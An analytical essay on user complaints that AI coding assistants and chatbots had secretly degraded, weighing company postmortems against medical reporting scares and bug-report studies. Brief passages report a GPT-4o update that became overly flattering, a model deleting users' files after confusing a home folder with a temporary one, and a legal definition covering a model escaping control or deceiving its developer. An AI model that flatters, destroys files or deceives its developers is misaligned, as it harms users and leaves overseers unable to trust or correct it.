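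Users were right that Claude Code was getting worse, but partly wrong about why. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) judged that Laurenzo's reported symptoms "align closely" with the three causes. The symptoms do match, but the dates fit badly, because the ratio of files read to files edited had fallen from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 a week later, before any of the three changes. In the discussion below bcherny's first reply, noxa, who wrote the analysis, also said that the decline had persisted with maximum effort set and adaptive thinking turned off. If those settings were in place throughout, the lower default effort could not have affected those sessions.

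The postmortem therefore doesn't explain most of the spring's best-documented complaint. Adaptive thinking, the new model or Vanik's change of workload could each have caused the decline. Repeating some of the February tasks with adaptive thinking on and off would have helped separate these causes.

Users can also give up a theory too soon. In *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer suggested on April 13 that the trouble came from a change in how long Anthropic kept conversations in temporary storage. That time had often dropped from an hour to five minutes, which could use up people's limits faster. After the postmortem, the developer withdrew this explanation and blamed the idle-session bug instead. But logs collected by another user, Sean Swanson, showed the storage change starting on March 6, twenty days before Anthropic introduced the bug, and an Anthropic employee had confirmed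 that the change was intentional. The bug therefore could not have started the problem, though it may have made it worse.

### Was the cut intentional?

Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, but it had deliberately lowered the default effort to medium. It said it did this to make responses faster, so the screen wouldn't seem frozen, and that medium effort also helped people get more out of their usage limits. Cherny had described the setting as a sweet spot for intelligence, latency and cost.

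The claim is compatible with the cut if "intentionally" refers to the aim, which was faster answers, and not to the slight loss of intelligence that Anthropic expected from its tests. But most people who say that a company weakened its product on purpose mean only that it knew what it was doing, and in that sense they were right about the default. They had less evidence for the claim that Anthropic did it to save money. Less reasoning saves the company money but also makes answers faster, so the change itself can't show which benefit mattered more.

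Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic made the change openly. According to Cherny and the postmortem, a message in the product announced it. One user replied that he hadn't known about the new default until the quality of the output "nosedived", and *Thinking Depth Regression* calls the change silent. Both accounts could be true if many people dismissed the message without reading it. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, so the company's choice of default largely determined which setting people used.

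### Speculation about scarce computing power

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the postmortem did little to calm speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power and had rationed it. The theory had a reasonable basis. Fortune (2026) had reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April. Anthropic had also had outages and tightened usage caps at peak hours. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours".

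A shortage of computing power gives a company a motive to cut quality, but it doesn't show that the company did. If the shortage had determined the default effort, Anthropic would have kept it low while the shortage lasted. Instead, it restored high effort on April 7 and gave the newer Opus 4.7 an even higher default, though it still described its infrastructure as stretched later that month. A believer could plausibly answer that angry customers forced Anthropic to raise it, but then the theory is compatible with both higher and lower effort during a shortage.

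One Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that "latency" was a convenient excuse for spending less on idle sessions. Anthropic also mentioned cost in its explanation, but described it as the users' cost of resuming a session. Deleting old reasoning would have reduced both the company's workload and the customer's usage, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

Other disputes were easier to check. Reddit users noticed that Claude Code passed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. The postmortem did not discuss this, but anyone could confirm it by switching on detailed logging. Another Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. But the phrase the user quoted, "short and concise", was not one of the word limits Anthropic had removed, so both accounts could be true.

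### The charge of gaslighting

Many users said that Anthropic had "gaslit" them. According to Nolan, the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Muratcan Koylan, who works at Sully.ai, wrote that paying users had begun to question the quality of their own work.

By late April there was good evidence that these users had been right about the decline. But gaslighting usually implies that the accused knows the truth. Anthropic's internal tests had failed to reproduce the problems, so staff who told users that nothing was wrong may have believed it. The accusation that the company "pretended nothing was wrong" also doesn't fit Cherny's reply of April 6, in which he named two changes that could have affected reasoning. Users had better reason to complain that he closed the issue the same day, before anyone had resolved the second problem he reported.

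Users made the same accusation of gaslighting when no fault was ever found. During the wave of complaints in 2024, Anthropic said it had changed nothing, and a Reddit user quoted by The Decoder was "sick of being gaslit". Some users also accused one another. According to the analysis, the community was gaslighting itself with advice to write better prompts.

### OpenAI's routing and model changes

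When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Many users found GPT-5 disappointing. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the automatic switch had been broken for part of the day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users had noticed a real fault, but it can't explain the complaints that continued after the repair.

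In late September 2025, subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed that GPT-5 was answering some of their messages, especially emotional ones. Some suspected that OpenAI was quietly retiring GPT-4o or saving money. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that moved sensitive messages to other models, one message at a time. OpenAI gave safety as the reason. It had announced on September 2 that it would soon send conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, but many users learned of this only when their chats changed.

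Users were right about the routing, but their own observations fit OpenAI's explanation for it better than cost-cutting. A system designed to save money would probably move long or demanding requests whatever their subject, and reasoning models usually cost more to run. Users could have tested this by sending emotional and neutral messages of equal length and recording which model answered. They still disagreed with OpenAI about how broadly it defined "sensitive" and whether it should override a paying adult's choice of model, which no measurement of quality would settle.

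OpenAI announced on July 29, 2026, that it had changed GPT-5.6 Sol after release, as the GardenBench researchers noted. The announcement confirms that a model can change without getting a new name, but it doesn't show that Sol's answers got worse. It also gives users a ready explanation for any later failure. The customer who said Sol was behaving like a fallback model complained in September, more than a month after the announcement, and OpenAI's support staff had confirmed an outage. To blame the July change, the customer would need to show that the trouble began in July.

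The September 2026 complaints about GPT-6 Astra included a claim, made in forum comments, that Chinese-language users were getting low-end models. Chinese users call a weakened model 降智, literally "lowered intelligence". 快科技 reported in a headline that OpenAI was working on a fix for 降智. This suggests that the company accepted there was a problem, but it does not confirm that Chinese-language users were getting low-end models.

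Testers could check whether language matters by sending the same questions in Chinese and English from one account, and whether location matters by comparing accounts in different countries. They would also need to connect to OpenAI directly, because a reseller could substitute a cheaper model without OpenAI's involvement. Some people in mainland China use resellers because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there.

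Even if the web page that identifies models by their "random" numbers found a reliable match with a cheaper model, that would not show whether OpenAI or a reseller had made the switch, or why.

### How much the record can show

Most of what anyone knows about the causes in these cases comes from the companies, which had reputations to protect. A bug is usually less embarrassing than a decision to ration quality, so a dishonest company might well blame a bug. A company's bug explanation is therefore only weak evidence against the theory that it deliberately weakened the model.

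Some details make Anthropic's accounts more credible. The company admitted that it had lowered the effort setting on purpose and that its tests had missed faults its customers noticed. Clive Chan, an engineer at its rival OpenAI, praised the 2025 postmortem, according to InfoQ, although he had no access to Anthropic's servers. The 2025 faults were on servers that only Anthropic and its suppliers could inspect. Outsiders could check more in 2026, because part of Claude Code runs on users' computers and they could compare the versions before and after a fix. A packaging mistake on March 31 also exposed about 510,000 lines of Claude Code's source code.

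Omissions are harder to detect than false statements. A postmortem lists the causes a company found and chose to publish, and neither of Anthropic's could rule out others. The delay in publishing also left users guessing. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, pointed out to LeadDev that the 2026 postmortem appeared about seven weeks after the first change.

Confirmed cases are also easier to remember than false alarms, because companies don't write postmortems for declines that didn't happen, and users who complained rarely return to say they were wrong. There is no complete list of complaint waves and their outcomes, so nobody knows what share were justified.

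If complaints are almost constant, some will come before every real fault. Suppose users complain loudly in ten months of the year, and confirmed faults occur in two months picked at random. The chance that both faults fall in months with complaints is 68%, even though the complaints carry no information about the faults. A sudden jump in complaints is better evidence of a fault. Anthropic saw negative reports spike on August 29, 2025, the day it changed its load balancing, but did not immediately connect the two.

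The record also leaves out real faults that companies never found or never disclosed. The 2024 complaints about Claude may have been a false alarm or may have had a cause that nobody traced. Anthropic's denial and the lack of a postmortem are consistent with both explanations.

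## How shared explanations affect which failures are reported and escalated

A company can fix a fault only if someone notices it and tells a person who can investigate. A user who gets a bad answer may say nothing, press a thumbs-down button, write on a forum, or open an issue on a public bug tracker. Journalists or regulators may take up the complaint later, or someone may add it to an incident database. A complaint escalates when someone passes it to a person with more power to investigate or act.

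A theory that many users share could change which AI failures they report and which ones staff escalate. Users may report more failures that fit the theory and fewer that don't. They may name a cause but leave out the details engineers need to reproduce the failure, and staff may stop taking a complaint seriously after reading it hundreds of times. No study seems to have measured any of these effects among AI users by comparing reports before and after a theory spread. The best measurements come from medicine and open-source software.

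### Buttons, posts and session IDs

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 people in May 2023 about giving feedback through ChatGPT. Users could rate an answer with a thumb up or down, add a comment, and tick boxes marking it as harmful, untrue or unhelpful. Cooper and Zafiroglu concluded that this design encouraged quick, individual ratings of performance and discouraged discussion among users. People therefore work out their theories elsewhere, and a thumbs-down doesn't show whether the user suspected quantization or disliked a joke.

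Ratings can also affect the model. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reviewed the feedback tools of 32 AI products and found that many were hard to locate or used unclear terms. They note that OpenAI partly blamed an overly flattering update to GPT-4o on a training signal that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If enough users saw short answers as a sign of nerfing and voted them down, they could push a company toward longer answers, even if the short ones were correct. This is a guess, and there is no evidence that it has happened.

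Where people complain affects what engineers can see. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Engineers may therefore have no conversation to examine even after a thousand forum posts, unless someone also submits one with the feedback button. Someone who thinks Anthropic weakened Claude on purpose has little reason to submit feedback, since they would assume the company already knows.

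In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone replied to the complaint by asking for a new example of the problem, the session ID, a report through the `/feedback` command and a support request. Another user agreed that the model had gotten worse and said they had gone back to older models for harder work. Switching models was sensible for that user, but it gave OpenAI no information it could use to trace the problem.

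### New Zealand's thyroxine scare

The clearest measurements of how publicity changes reporting come from medicine. About 70,000 New Zealanders took thyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and Eltroxin was the only brand the government paid for. In 2007 its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, moved production from Canada to Germany and changed the tablets' size, color and inactive ingredients. The active ingredient stayed the same, and in independent tests the new tablets delivered it equally well.

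Rumors spread online that the tablets came from India, contained genetically modified ingredients, and were meant to save money for Pharmac, the government's drug-buying agency. The new tablets actually cost more than the old ones.

The national monitoring center had received 14 reports of suspected reactions to thyroxine in the previous 30 years. In the 18 months after the tablets changed, it received more than 1,400, about 2,000 times the earlier yearly rate. Most came after the news coverage. According to bpac, a New Zealand organization that advises prescribers, the center had received 462 reports about the new tablets by August 4, 2008. It received 43 of them in the first eight months and 419 in the seven weeks after media stories appeared in mid-June.

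In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared the month before each of three television stories in 2008 with the month after.

| Television story | Median reports per day, month before | Median reports per day, month after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 13.5 |
| Second | 6 | 18.5 |
| Third | 12 | 15.5 |

After the first television story, reports of the symptoms it had mentioned rose most. After the second, only the symptoms mentioned on television were reported significantly more often. The rise after the third could be due to chance. This is nearly a direct measurement of people reporting more of whatever fits a public story, although there was no comparison group that had missed the broadcasts.

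Reports were also more common in regions with more media coverage. Auckland, where local media paid the story little attention, had 31% of the population but produced 16% of the reports. Three regions with extensive newspaper coverage had 22% of the population and produced 41%, or about 3.6 times as many reports per person as Auckland. Reports peaked at 492 in September 2008 and fell to 21 in November, after the government announced an alternative brand. Yet in June 2009 about 80% of thyroxine patients were still taking the new Eltroxin.

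*Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety* (Dew, Gardner and colleagues, 2018) offers a different explanation for the same rise. Patients and doctors normally report only a small share of drug reactions, so the coverage may have prompted people to report real reactions they would otherwise not have reported. The number of reports is compatible with this. Two versions of a drug can be equivalent on average while as many as 5% of patients respond to them differently. In New Zealand that would be 3,500 people, more than twice the number of reports.

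But many of the reported symptoms, such as itching and eye pain, are not typical of a wrong thyroxine dose. Television may have led people to blame the tablets for unrelated symptoms, or it may have helped them recognize a connection. The monitoring center's counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but blood tests would help. Evidence from other brand changes is mixed. *Hypothyroidism*, a medical review, describes a Dutch study in which between 24% and 63% of patients showed signs of too high a dose after switching from one thyroxine brand to others at the same dose. Another study of brand switches found no change.

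Whatever caused the symptoms, the volume of reports led New Zealand to approve two more brands and its health ministry to ask the British medicines regulator to review the response. Medsafe's *MHRA Independent Eltroxin Review* (2013) reports that the British reviewers judged Medsafe, New Zealand's regulator, to have acted appropriately.

The parallel with AI is limited. Expecting a drug to cause harm can produce real symptoms (the nocebo effect), but believing that Claude has declined can't make Claude's code fail. The belief could still make a user notice more errors, blame the company for them, and tell others. An article about nerfing could therefore increase complaints, as the television stories did, but that is an inference from medicine.

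### Failures that nobody connects to a cause

The Eltroxin formula also changed in Israel, in February 2011. Patients told doctors about symptoms, but the doctors didn't know that the tablets had changed. According to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, they therefore didn't attribute the symptoms to the new formula, and only some of the cases reached the health ministry, partly because clinics had no duty to report them. The lack of an explanation connecting the cases also kept many of them from reaching the ministry.

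In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Kris Kang, a head of product at JetBrains, says that when companies don't announce changes, developers can't tell whether the problem lies in their code, their prompt, the model or their other tools. Someone who blames their own prompt will rewrite it and report nothing. A rumor that the model has changed may lead that person to complain, even if the rumor is wrong about the cause.

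A popular theory could also draw attention away from other failures. In France, Levothyrox, a reformulated thyroxine drug, attracted wide media coverage in 2017. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* reports that patients described about 32,000 adverse effects that year, 42% of all those collected in the country. In Nice, 1,372 of the 1,544 reports that researchers reviewed concerned Levothyrox. One controversy can therefore take up much of a monitoring center's time, but this doesn't show that people reported fewer problems with other drugs, whose share of reports could fall even if their number stayed level.

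Some failures spread more easily because they are funny. In *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, Sarkar (2025) discusses three famous cases in which AI systems recommended glue to keep cheese on pizza, advised people to eat a small rock every day, and counted two Rs in "strawberry". Sarkar argues that such answers spread because they are short and absurd. Once an example is famous, people ask the question to get the wrong answer, and a correct one would disappoint them.

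Jokes about famous AI mistakes favor failures that fit in a screenshot and happen every time. The 2025 routing error, which made Claude worse for only some users, did neither. Sarkar advises researchers not to use such jokes as evidence, because doing so can undermine attention to genuine failures. Sarkar's essay contains no measurements, so it isn't evidence that famous mistakes reduce reports of subtler ones.

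### Naming a cause but leaving out the details

In *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (2008), Bettenburg and colleagues analyzed 466 survey responses from developers and users of the open-source projects Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. Most developers said it helped to have steps to reproduce the problem, a test case, and a stack trace, which lists what the program was doing when it failed. Users found these the hardest to provide.

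In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how missing details affect bug reports. They used language models to classify 120,918 reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Three human reviewers settled the cases where two models disagreed. Of the reports with no known AI involvement, 38% lacked adequate steps to reproduce the problem and 43% lacked an adequate description of what the user had expected to happen.

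The researchers then examined the 68,773 reports on which the project's maintainers had reached a verdict. After adjusting for other differences, they found that a report was less likely to be confirmed as a bug if it didn't identify the affected part of the software (odds ratio 0.67) or lacked steps to reproduce the problem (0.83). For a report that would otherwise have an even chance of confirmation, those ratios lower the chance to about 40% and 45%. The true effect of leaving out details may be larger, because the calculation excludes the 43% of reports without a clear verdict, and vague reports may be especially likely to lack one.

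Naming a cause is not harmful in itself. The odds that a report was confirmed were 1.42 times as high when people had used AI to help diagnose the problem, and 2.25 times as high when they had used it to help reproduce the problem. Using AI to write the report made no clear difference. But maintainers were more likely to cite incorrect claims when they rejected a report that involved AI.

Armin Ronacher, who maintains a coding tool called Pi, describes AI-written reports of this kind as "complete guesswork on root causes" and asks people to write only what they did, what they expected, what happened instead, and the exact error (quoted in Willison, 2026). A wrong guess can also mislead the AI agent Ronacher uses to find the fault, because the agent is given the text of the issue as instructions.

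Users have good reason to be careful when guessing why a model failed. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 705 failures reported by people who ran DeepSeek, Llama or Qwen models on their own equipment. About 45% came from the surrounding software and hardware, such as incompatible versions of a library, and another 25% came from users' settings or mistakes.

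In 239 of the cases, the model's output was wrong, garbled or repetitive, or further training went wrong. These cases most resemble the complaints that users of commercial chatbots make. Quantization and other problems with numerical precision caused at most 35 of them, so a forum that blamed every bad output on quantization would have been right at most about one time in seven. The proportions may be very different for ChatGPT or Claude, whose users don't install the software that runs the model, but it would be just as hard to infer the cause from the symptom.

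Yu and colleagues began with 5,302 issues and kept only those where they could confirm a definite failure, which excluded many of the vaguest reports. They could not find a cause for 20 of the 705 failures, typically because the reports and discussions contained too little information. Because of this filtering, the low figure doesn't show that users usually supply enough detail.

### How one precise report found a hidden fault

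In September and October 2025, users increasingly complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had gotten worse. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes the investigation that followed. The company had seen no immediate sign of a problem in its own use of Codex or its main product statistics, but it assigned engineers to the complaints full-time.

OpenAI changed the feedback command so that users could mark a result as good, bad or a bug, and engineers could trace a report to the exact hardware that produced the answer. The company was soon sorting more than 100 issues a day. It found no single large fault, but it removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse. It also fixed a bug that made answers switch languages mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

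Users had also complained that tasks took longer. Some of the conversations they submitted showed Codex retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, so a whole task could be slow even when individual responses were fast. Engineers who relied only on OpenAI's average response time, which had improved, would have missed this.

They did miss another fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch describes how a Codex release of October 1, 2025 removed settings that tell programs where to find certain software libraries. On some setups, programs that Codex started then fell back on much slower methods. One calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. The user says that people with such problems complained generally that Codex felt slow, and that these complaints were hard to trace to one cause.

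On January 8, 2026, the user posted an issue that named the change responsible and included a short test and timings, so an engineer could check the cause in minutes. OpenAI merged a fix the next day. This is one success described by the user who achieved it, and most users could not have done the same work.

Users can report a failure precisely without explaining it. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison (2026) quotes the company's finding that this mostly happened when users gave Codex full access without safety restrictions and the model then confused a user's home folder with a temporary one. "It deleted my files" is a more useful report than "it got dumber" because engineers know what to look for.

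Anthropic likewise said that it identified and fixed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 thanks to people who had used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. In its September 2025 status notice, reproduced in IsDown (2025), it also credited "detailed community reports". These are companies' own statements about what helped, and neither gives the number of useful reports or the number engineers set aside.

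### When staff have heard it before

Developers have reason to doubt the average report. In *How Power Users Help and Hinder Open Bug Reporting* (2010), Ko and Chilana studied about 150,000 people who had reported problems to Mozilla over 11 years but had never been assigned a problem to fix. Most of their reports turned into requests for help, duplicates of known problems, or requests for features that few people needed. The reports that led to changes came from a much smaller group of experienced, frequent reporters.

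Trackers for AI coding tools also contain many unhelpful reports. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) collected 6,051 closed issues labeled as bugs from the trackers of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The researchers discarded 36% of them as duplicates, tests, reports about abandoned features, or user mistakes.

Companies use software to handle the volume of reports. *Claude Code's Issue Tracker at Scale*, an analysis that Claude wrote at a user's request, estimates that the tracker received 2,000 to 2,500 new issues a week and that bots made 49% to 71% of closures. According to an independent analysis cited in AI Productivity's *Claude Code's 32K Issue Tracker Tells a Story Anthropic Probably Doesn't Love*, bots marked about 9,990 issues as duplicates and closed 3,092 for inactivity.

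The same article describes 12 issues, with more than 70 comments, about disappearing session names. One user traced the cause on February 6, 2026. Anthropic released a fix on February 23, but a new version undid it three hours later, and no employee had replied publicly by mid-March. The users' theory was apparently correct and precise, so the lack of a reply can't be explained by vagueness or a history of false claims. Staff may have read the issues without replying, or they may have had too many to answer.

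Closing duplicate reports could hide a fault if users give different problems the same name. Two people may both title an issue "Claude has been nerfed," one because Claude forgets instructions and the other because it writes broken code. A bot or an employee might then close one as a duplicate of the other. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

A shared label can also make a new fault harder to see in the totals. Suppose a company normally gets 1,000 complaints a week that its model has become worse, give or take 200. A new fault that adds 100 complaints would not stand out. If 50 of those people instead reported Thai characters in English answers, a fault normally reported once a week, staff would notice at once. Anthropic had trouble telling the first reports of March 2026 from normal variation, and InfoQ quotes its description of the 2025 complaints as "a confusing mix of reports"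 that pointed to no single cause.

The evidence doesn't show in either case that staff discounted the complaints because they had heard similar ones before. The 2025 faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which would have been confusing even if nobody had heard of nerfing. In 2026, two unrelated experiments made the idle-session bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal systems, and the other hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic has since promised that more of its employees will use exactly the same version as customers. OpenAI had made a similar change during its Codex investigation.

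Liu and colleagues provide the closest measurement of unequal attention. Maintainers took 0.93 fewer actions per report, such as asking questions or testing code, on AI-discovered bugs than on comparable reports. They had not reached a clear verdict on 62% of the AI-discovered bugs. Maintainers may have distrusted these reports after seeing many bad ones, but the reports also more often described theoretical flaws in code, which are hard to confirm. The study compared reports by who found the bug, not by whether the complaint was familiar, so it is only weak evidence that shared explanations lead people to discount reports.

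Too many poor reports can also lead developers to close a reporting channel to everyone. In January 2026, the developers of the networking tool curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws after the share that identified real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. Liu and colleagues note that the share had recovered to about 16% by April.

### From complaints to journalists and regulators

News coverage can help a complaint escalate. In 2025, The Decoder contacted Anthropic about weeks of complaints that Claude had become worse at coding, and the company confirmed bugs the following week. Anthropic was already investigating, so the outlet's questions may not have caused the announcement. Reporters also choose which complaints to cover, and an accusation that a company secretly weakened its model makes a better headline than a bug in how the software selects tokens.

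Incident databases depend heavily on which failures the press covers. Anyone can submit an entry to the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, but the entries rest on published reports, mostly news stories. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from news articles. Both focus on harm or potential harm to people, property or the environment. A fault that makes a chatbot forget instructions for two weeks will rarely qualify unless someone can point to damage.

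The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, takes complaints directly from the public. In October 2025, WIRED reported on about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT that it had obtained from the agency. Most were about everyday problems, such as canceling a subscription or getting unsatisfactory answers. At least seven people said ChatGPT had contributed to delusions, paranoia or other mental crises. Several complainants had turned to the agency because they couldn't reach anyone at OpenAI.

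Two hundred complaints in nearly three years is far fewer than the number of issues Claude Code's tracker receives in a week. Most AI users apparently don't think of a consumer agency when a model disappoints them. The seven serious complaints are too few to show whether news about "AI psychosis" encouraged people to file them, though the thyroxine scare is a reason to compare their dates with the coverage. The agency generally uses complaints to look for patterns and build cases rather than to resolve each one, so a complaint doesn't guarantee an investigation.

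California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of a "critical safety incident" from AI developers and members of the public. Complaints about nerfing don't qualify, because the term covers only extreme events, such as a model escaping control and causing death or injury, or deceiving its developer in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe.

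New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Under both laws, user complaints about ordinary failures could matter indirectly by leading a company to discover an incident serious enough to report. A company used to ignoring familiar complaints might discover such an incident late.

### The case for suspicious users

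Users' suspicions have exposed problems that companies missed. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos, Eslami and Holstein, 2021) describes how people detect and investigate harmful algorithmic behavior through ordinary use. In one case from 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping seemed to favor white faces over Black ones in photo previews. Others posted their own test images, and the company investigated.

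Twitter's analysis, published in 2021, found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favor of white people and an 8% departure in favor of women. Users had found a real fault, but the effect was much smaller than the most striking examples implied. Those examples were mostly about race, although the difference between men and women was larger. Users had looked mainly for the version of the fault that fitted their theory.

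The users in this case could post two photographs and let everyone see the result, but a claim that a company gives some accounts a weaker model is much harder to test. Shen and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for suspicion that leads people to run repeatable tests. Vague suspicion can have some value too, since OpenAI would probably not have put engineers on the Codex problem full-time without users' complaints, even though the complaints did not identify a cause.

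### Reporting channels that ask for evidence

Structured forms can help people describe a failure. *WeAudit* (2025) tested a system in which users looked for harmful behavior in AI image generators and wrote structured reports. Of 45 users, 31 said the structure helped them express their thoughts and understand the harm. AI professionals found it useful to have users explain in their reports why an output was harmful and to whom.

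Other users then checked the reports. For most reports, a majority could understand why the reporter considered the behavior harmful. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm but most of these users did not. A company that used such votes to decide what to investigate could overlook reports of unfamiliar harms, which a popular theory already makes less visible.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting many people's reports about an AI system to find patterns that no single report would reveal. It acknowledges that the reports would be one-sided, that some people might try to manipulate the results, and that others would not know the system existed. A nerfing campaign, in which a forum urges its members to report that a model has declined, would test this approach because the organizers would need to separate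 those reports from ones that people had made independently.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three ways to help outside researchers and other people report flaws they find in AI systems: standard report forms, company programs that accept many kinds of flaws and give legal protection to people who report them in good faith, and shared arrangements for passing a report to every developer whose system might have the same flaw. These would suit someone like the Codex user with the short test and timings. A person who has noticed only that a chatbot seems worse would still need a simpler form.

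A report form could ask for the product, the time, the prompt, the answer, and what the user had expected, with a separate optional box for the suspected cause. Engineers could then group reports by symptom and read the theories afterward. A company could test the design by randomly giving some users this form and others a single blank field, then comparing how many reported failures from each group its engineers could reproduce.
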